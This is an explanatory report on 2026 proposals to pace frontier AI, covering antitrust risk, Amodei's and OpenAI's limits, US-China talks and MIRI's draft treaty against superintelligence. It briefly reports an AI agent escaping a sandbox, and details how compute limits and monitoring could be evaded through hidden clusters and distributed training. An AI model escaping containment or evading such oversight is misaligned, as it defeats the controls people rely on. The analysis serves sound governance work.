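*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several companies agree to release better products later, their customers lose the benefit of competition between them, much as they would if the companies agreed on a price. Each company may slow down by itself, but the coordination that would make a slowdown effective also creates the legal risk.

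Safety is a weak defense against an antitrust charge. In 1978 an American engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument, holding that an industry cannot excuse itself from competition by claiming that competition is harmful. There is good reason to be suspicious of such claims. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using joint research as cover for a conspiracy to delay pollution controls. A company that loses a private antitrust case must pay three times the damage it caused, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for the most serious agreements.

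Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI within days of Amodei's essay, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement exists, and an executive who praises a rival's plan has not necessarily joined it. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even public discussion of a common pace.

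AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and think safety talks can go ahead without an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) had contributors debate whether existing law already leaves room for genuine safety cooperation or agencies need to issue clearer guidance.

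The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing incident reports or methods for testing models is probably safe because it restricts nobody's products. Agreeing to hold back a model until a certain date is much riskier. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this risk, since obeying a statute is not conspiracy, and competitors are generally free to lobby for such a law together. Constantin observes that the companies have nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe. Under European competition law, they generally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption.

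### Five principles for a law

On November 30, Amodei proposed such a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test and audit the models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
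- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Assessment at the start of training would cover the testing period, which reviews of finished models miss. The proposal is also tougher than the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, provided it followed a well-defined administrative process. It would no longer have to persuade a court that catastrophe was imminent. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements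 that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that compliance should not protect a company from being sued.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the risk assessments, audits and evaluators on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. He also thinks the government should be able to block models, but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can count arithmetic operations without deciding whether a model is safe. However, a cap would also stop some safety research unless the law exempted it.

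### What Anthropic has done

Amodei announced that Anthropic, before any law required it, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, dates the delay from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and smaller-scale research continues. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research better ones.

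The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Investors seem to have expected little cost from any of this. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's share price was up about 8 percent in early trading that day.

### How six weeks become three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Its forecasters simulate AI doing a growing share of AI research, which speeds up AI progress, and compare when the AI reaches certain milestones with and without a given policy. The results are uncertain, and Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

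The effect is small because pretraining is only one part of the work. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can still test new methods and improve existing models, with help from the best model they already have. When the run begins, it can use whatever they have learned in the meantime. What they lose is the extra speed the new model would have given them, so roughly

progress lost = length of delay × extra research speed from the missing model.

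If the new model would have made research 6 percent faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days. The 6 percent figure is illustrative, and the project's simulation is more complicated, but the calculation shows how a delay of weeks can set research back by only days.

A waiting period that applies to every new AI model causes a longer delay, because postponing one improvement also postpones those that build on it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's forecasting model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive under the waiting periods, while Lifland looked at two earlier milestones.

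| Policy | Median delay in the simulations |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks; superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months |

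None of these is close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. At the rate in the third row, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.1 days, so gaining a year would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be longer, because the benefit per day is lower for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day one. Lifland's figures for the 60-day wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

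The simulations measure how much time a pause gains, but they don't measure safety. Six weeks of better security could prevent a theft of the model's weights even if the pause delayed dangerous capabilities by only three days. A single company's pause also can't gain the world more time than that company's lead, because a competitor will reach the dangerous capability once the lead runs out. If Anthropic were 30 days ahead and stopped all research for 42 days, the world would gain at most 30 days.

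### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how capable their models may become. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits in November. On November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under these principles, AI could exceed human abilities only up to a limit, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

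The limits need a common measure, and OpenAI favors perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. (In practice models work with tokens, which are often parts of words.) If the probabilities for a passage of N words are p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

perplexity = e^loss.

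A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If it improved to 1/6, its perplexity would fall to 6. A lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity. A company that reached the minimum would have to stop until it could show, for example, that people could still monitor what its models did.

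Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, which companies rarely do. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds it much less suitable as the basis for a limit, because it does not measure the skills models gain after pretraining, which are a large part of what makes them capable. At that stage, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems.

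Kaplan also warns that companies could easily game the measure. Companies usually have an incentive to make their models look better than they are on benchmarks, but a limit would reverse that incentive. A company could stop pretraining just above the floor and then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which Kaplan expects the limit to encourage. It could also train mostly on computer code, so that the model scored poorly on ordinary prose but was still very good at hacking. Even honest companies would get different scores if they used different test passages or divided words into tokens differently. An independent body could solve this last problem by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring it per character, but it would still need another way to measure the effects of reinforcement learning.

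OpenAI's proposal has larger gaps than its choice of measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal sets no first limit, names no one to check compliance and includes no penalty for breaking the rules. Both the chance of detection and the penalty in the deterrence formula are therefore unknown. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. As evidence, it cites its own decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment).

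### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

After Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his second essay. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not make either country develop AI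 more slowly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their strategic arsenals until 1972.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

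An unwritten agreement is hard to enforce because each side can later remember it differently. Even if both governments kept a human in charge of every military decision, they could still race to build superintelligence. As of early December, neither had publicly accepted any limit on training AI models.

Amodei wants to pursue these talks while keeping American controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also supports three bills to tighten them. The controls may give American companies time to slow down safely, but they could also make Chinese officials suspect that an offer to slow down together is a plan to make the American lead permanent. Soviet officials had a similar complaint in 1946, when Baruch asked them to open their mines while the United States kept its bombs.

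### The United Nations

In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. A year earlier, during the General Assembly's annual meeting, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, had called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments had not reached one.

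The UN has made more progress on gathering evidence. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report. The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the findings. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel may inform policy but may not prescribe it, and it has no right to inspect a company or demand data.

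A scientific panel can still be useful, since governments that disagree about the danger are unlikely to agree on a remedy. But it may take a long time to have any effect. The UN set up its climate panel in 1988, and governments adopted the first treaty with binding emission targets in 1997. If AI followed the same schedule, the first binding limits would come in 2034.

The table compares the efforts to slow AI. The last row counts from the public statement of May 2023, as in the comparison of existing oversight.

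| | Anthropic's commitments | OpenAI's proposed limits | US-China talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would be bound | Anthropic | Frontier companies that agreed | Both governments |
| Scarce input | Advanced chips, but the commitments do not limit their use for other research | Advanced chips, but the limit applies to perplexity | Advanced chips, which the United States restricts separately |
| Can outsiders see a violation? | Embedded evaluators probably can | No checker named | No method agreed |
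| Who can enforce the rule | Anthropic | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Time from the 2023 warning | 3 years 6 months to a voluntary 14-day wait | No limit yet | 3 years 4 months to an incident channel; no limit yet |

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A general slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, so the leader has the most to gain from it.

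Amodei's motives do not determine whether a slowdown is a good idea, and Karpf is willing to suppose his concern is genuine. The objection matters more for the design of the rules. A company that chooses its own waiting period can also shorten it when a competitor catches up. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this by asking for binding law, though his company would still heavily influence the drafting.

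### Whether slowing down helps China

Amodei largely accepts the objection that rivals would use a slowdown to catch up. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, especially if export controls keep China short of chips. But the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so a slowdown of several years would use up the lead unless China slowed too.

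This argument assumes that the Chinese government is determined to reach superintelligence first, and nobody has shown that it is. Chinese companies compete hard to build better models, but that is weak evidence of a national plan to build AI that no human could control. Such AI would threaten the Communist Party as much as anyone else. A Chinese lead could still be dangerous without such a plan, because AI well short of superintelligence can find flaws in an enemy's computers or strengthen a surveillance state. Uncertainty about China's intentions is a reason to find out what it would accept before deciding that a race is unavoidable.

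Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. In July his organization called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

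If the United States paused before negotiations, the sacrifice would make the pause a credible signal. But pausing would also use up the American lead, which gives China a reason to bargain, and China could gain by prolonging the talks. The negotiations over the Baruch Plan lasted more than three years, far longer than the American lead in AI.

### Whether pacing is too weak

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he seems to think a slowdown among American companies could achieve most of that reduction. Lifland expects it to take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe with high confidence, even if AI helps with the research. If he is right, the American lead over China is too short to allow the slowdown needed, and an agreement with China is essential.

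The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even the idea of pacing is a mistake. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. After Amodei's first essay, he likened the proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have written 85. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, a 14-day wait for each would gain at most 84 days. Gould and Bostock's simulation gives less than half of that.

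Häggström wants Anthropic to stop and raise the alarm, whatever its competitors do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against this strategy, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have criticized his argument. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would probably continue, and the world would lose a developer that publishes its own failures and lets in outside evaluators. But Anthropic's presence at the frontier also pushes its competitors to move faster. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that a leading company can pull others toward better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that this also draws them into a race to superintelligence, and that the safety standard they end up with is still "woefully inadequate".

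## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Amodei's and OpenAI's plans would let AI companies keep improving their models, but more slowly. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published the text of a treaty that would make them stop, possibly for decades. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, had argued in a book that September that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a government's support for a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms people at every task.

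### What the treaty would forbid

The main limits apply to training compute.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ added to a model that already exists | Banned |

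The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and because they expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect. The compute count includes reinforcement learning, so a company could not use the loophole that Kaplan found in OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity.

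To prevent secret training, the treaty would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Companies could leave large data centers where they are and admit inspectors. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely.

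The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across scattered sites. Some of this research could continue under supervision, but members would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the rest. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

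An Executive Council would run the system. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council could change the thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The two could also amend the treaty for everyone else. Scher and colleagues defend this by saying it reflects who leads in AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has two classes of member, but its five nuclear powers cannot amend it by themselves. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

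Governments could work toward the treaty in stages. In one hypothetical sequence, the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they set up secure channels, exchange confidential lists of data centers every year and give notice of large training runs. They then negotiate limits and test inspections on each other before the full treaty takes effect. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

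### How long a hidden cluster would need

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job uses about half of that. Therefore

training time = training compute / (number of chips × 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second).

For 16 chips and 10²² operations, this gives 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. The table shows the formula's results for larger clusters and the dates by which members would have to register them.

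| Chips | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 231 days | 63 years | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 6.3 years | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 231 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Day 1 |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast and so halves their times. By their figures, a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned run in 11.7 days and a cluster of 100 in 117 days, which explains the deadlines of day 10 and day 100. This schedule comes from an appendix. The treaty's main text is stricter and gives members 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Two years is probably more realistic for the smallest clusters, because Scher and colleagues expect them to be hard to find.

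Training a model with 10²⁴ operations would break the treaty, but it would not produce superintelligence, because many existing models were trained with more. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. If it took 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 hidden chips would need more than six years, giving inspectors plenty of time to find the chips.

### Verification, step by step

Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Owners would declare their clusters, and officials would compare the declarations with chip and server companies' sales records. Large data centers use too much power to hide easily. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, but 1,000 draw only 0.7 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below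 100. Each country would search its own territory, and the other country would check the results with satellite images, samples of sales data, and interviews with people who build and maintain data centers.

Sales records miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. One percent of the lower figure would be enough for a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips.

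Tracking new chips is easier. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered data center, and a factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had already concluded that tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. But China is building its own supply chain, so the number of places to monitor will probably grow.

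Inspectors would then have to determine what the registered chips are doing. Running an existing model for customers would be legal, but using the same chips to train a much larger one would not. One way to allow only the first is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. In ordinary training, chips repeatedly exchange corrections to all of the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes. Chatbots send out only text, so a group of chips producing a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs a connection of 4 megabytes a second. A single training exchange over that connection would take about 14 hours, and training requires many thousands of exchanges.

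Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. They think engineers could set these up with minor changes to existing technology. But a single group could reach 10²⁴ operations in about six months, by the formula above, so inspectors would need a second method.

A data center could, for example, keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun random pieces to see whether the results match. If 2 percent of the log were false, checking 150 pieces would give a 95 percent chance of finding a false entry. But the log may contain commercial or military secrets, so inspectors would have to rerun the work at a computing facility that both governments trust, and none exists. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn the chips off.

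None of this would detect a better algorithm that someone worked out on a whiteboard, so American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations that used to develop frontier AI. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and confidentiality agreements could not be used to silence them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

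Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If each person in a secret project has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent with 100 people but only about 10 percent with five. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might report it.

The methods differ greatly in how ready they are.

| Method | Readiness |
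|---|---|
| Inspections, cameras and sales records | Available now, if governments allow access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Available now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | Perhaps less than two years to design and test, then installation |
| Chips that report their own location | Needs better protection against tampering |
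| Rerunning logged work | Needs computers that both governments trust |

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they reviewed would take years to develop, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data center and count the chips do not need the chips to report their location.

### How the limits erode

Better algorithms would weaken the limits most. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same control over secret training, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall to

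16 / 3ᵗ

after t years. That is about five chips after one year and a single chip after two and a half. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the ban after a little more than four years.

The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 in a single step, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The yearly estimate also predates AI models doing much of the work of improving AI, so the current rate may be higher. If the compute required fell to a tenth each year, the limit would have to drop to one chip in about 14 months. This falling requirement is the main reason for restricting research, which Scher and colleagues say they would prefer not to do.

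Lower-precision arithmetic has a smaller effect. Sixteen chips that would take four years to reach 10²⁴ operations could do it in two with 8-bit numbers, or in about one with 4-bit numbers if the chips support them. The treaty counts every low-precision operation in full, so a company could not legally use low precision to train a larger model. But it measures hardware by speed multiplied by the number of bits in each value, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits still counts as one chip.

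Distributed training, which spreads one job over many sites, would make cheating harder to detect. A cheater could split 1,008 chips into 63 groups of 16, each within the limit. Connecting the groups for a single job would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Even if slow links cut the chips' efficiency to a quarter, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three months. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a method called DiLoCo could train small models about as well as usual with 500 times less communication. On the slow connection described above, this would reduce the average communication time per training step from 14 hours to 100 seconds. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban to push cheaters toward distributed training, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

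### Chips and fissile material

Supporters of an AI treaty often compare advanced chips to the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors track.

| | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few states | A few companies |
| Civilian demand | Small | Very large |
| How inspectors count it | By weight, with measurement errors | One by one |
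| What outsiders can detect | Radiation and tiny particles | Power use and heat, at large sites |
| Dangerous quantity | About 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Unknown, and falling as algorithms improve |
| Useful life | Far longer than any treaty | A few years |
| What a violator makes | A bomb, which can explode once | A model, which others can copy |

Chips are in some ways easier for inspectors to deal with than plutonium. Inspectors can count chips one by one, whereas a large reprocessing plant can lose track of several bombs' worth of plutonium through measurement error alone. Stolen chips also become outdated, unlike plutonium, which stays usable for decades.

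Defining the dangerous quantity is a more serious problem. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, so the IAEA has been able to use the same threshold for decades. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold without knowing where the danger begins. Seizing the chips after a model is finished may also achieve nothing, because the violator can copy the model and run it on other computers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable hard drive.

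### Enforcement with two vetoes

A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, due within five days. The council could then order a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. These deadlines are much shorter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's because a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned training run in two or three weeks.

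The council could order these inspections only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. No state can block an inspection alone under that convention, but their version would let the two countries that most need watching do so. It also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. If a hidden cluster could be in any of 200 buildings, 20 inspections would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. But both governments would still use their own spies and satellites, and each could treat the other's refusal of an inspection as a warning.

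If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could take "Protective Actions", from sabotaging a project's computers to bombing its data centers. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell out these consequences because they think clear ones deter cheating better than implied ones. That may be true for a small state, but it is much harder to believe that the United States would bomb a data center in China, or that China would honor a promise not to retaliate.

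A state could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state can leave on three months' notice and keep its enrichment plants. Nobody could easily force a superpower to follow the stricter rule, so Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. These would make withdrawal less dangerous, but they would give hackers a way to destroy a country's computing power.

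### Objections and replies

Research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want legal, paid work, and that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large project with many researchers and chips. They also cite precedents such as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could explore a new approach to AI undetected. If that approach needed little computing power, the limits on chips would not stop it either.

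The treaty also assumes that both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear losing a race to build it. "There is not yet political will to implement this agreement," Scher and colleagues write, though they expect leaders to act once they understand the risk. But leaders could understand the arguments and still think the risk is small, or that their own country can manage it. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In Gan's example, restraint is rational only if each country can verify that the other is complying. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar point and proposes a pact that would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

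China would also have to believe that the terms were fair. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. MIRI's treaty gives the two countries equal votes, and MIRI acknowledges that it would give up America's technological lead. But each country could keep running the models it already has, so the one with better models would keep some advantage while the halt lasted.

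A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. Whether it would be worthwhile depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. About 60 million people die each year. If faster AI progress would prevent one in ten of these deaths, and a halt would remove a 10 percent risk of human extinction, the halt would lead to 6 million more deaths a year but save an average of 830 million lives. It would therefore be worthwhile for up to 138 years. If the risk were only 0.1 percent, the halt would save an average of 8.3 million lives and stop being worthwhile after about 17 months. This calculation is crude because it leaves out future generations and assumes that the halt works.

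Some critics worry that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, because it would require states to monitor researchers and gather computing power in places they can watch. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first controlled superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer, could gain unrivaled power. This reply is persuasive only if someone is likely to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. The treaty would also let governments keep using existing AI for surveillance and propaganda.

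The objection that powerful models already exist has become more serious since the draft appeared. If a model's weights are public, the treaty limits only how much further people can train it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models could do little to advance superintelligence, so they concentrated on training. By the fall of 2026, models were helping to build their successors. Scher and colleagues had warned that a treaty signed after this point would also need to control what models are used for, which would require more intrusive monitoring and might make verification impossible.

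### Other institutional designs

Belfield proposes an international inspection agency that would let countries keep developing AI and check that they followed common standards. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog also argues for a dedicated institution and notes that in July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose one. Governments would give up much less than under MIRI's treaty, so they might agree sooner. But the agency would have to judge whether models were safe, as well as compare measured quantities with declared ones as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and colleagues object that no regulator or standards body yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. The agency could begin by counting chips and verifying training compute, which would give it experience that a stricter treaty would need.

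A single international project would resemble the 1946 plan for ownership of atomic energy. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only organization allowed to develop advanced AI. Any other large project would be a warning sign, as an unauthorized uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. Member states would still have to agree on who controlled the results, and the project could build something dangerous itself. Scher and colleagues would accept a cautious, globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt, but only after researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

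Licensing with audits would keep development in companies' hands. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) notes that licenses could apply to acquiring the hardware, training a model or releasing it, and that the regulator would need real power and expertise. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to report every quarter on how far they had automated AI research. It would also have the US government accredit private auditors and assign some of the audits itself, whereas each company chooses its own auditor under the White House accord. Licensing works best when a regulator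 can measure a product's risks before approving it, which is still difficult for AI. Each country would also have to trust the other's regulator or be allowed to check its work.

Governments could also rely on existing international law. An article on Just Security points out that the International Court of Justice has applied the ban on the use of force and the laws of war to all weapons, regardless of their technology. States can usually interpret general rules to cover new inventions, so they would not need to negotiate a treaty first. But these rules do not limit training or provide for inspections of data centers. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent new legal efforts to regulate AI. Existing law could also obstruct MIRI's treaty, which invokes the right of self-defense to justify early strikes, even against states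 that never joined. The United Nations Charter recognizes that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would not count training a model as an attack.

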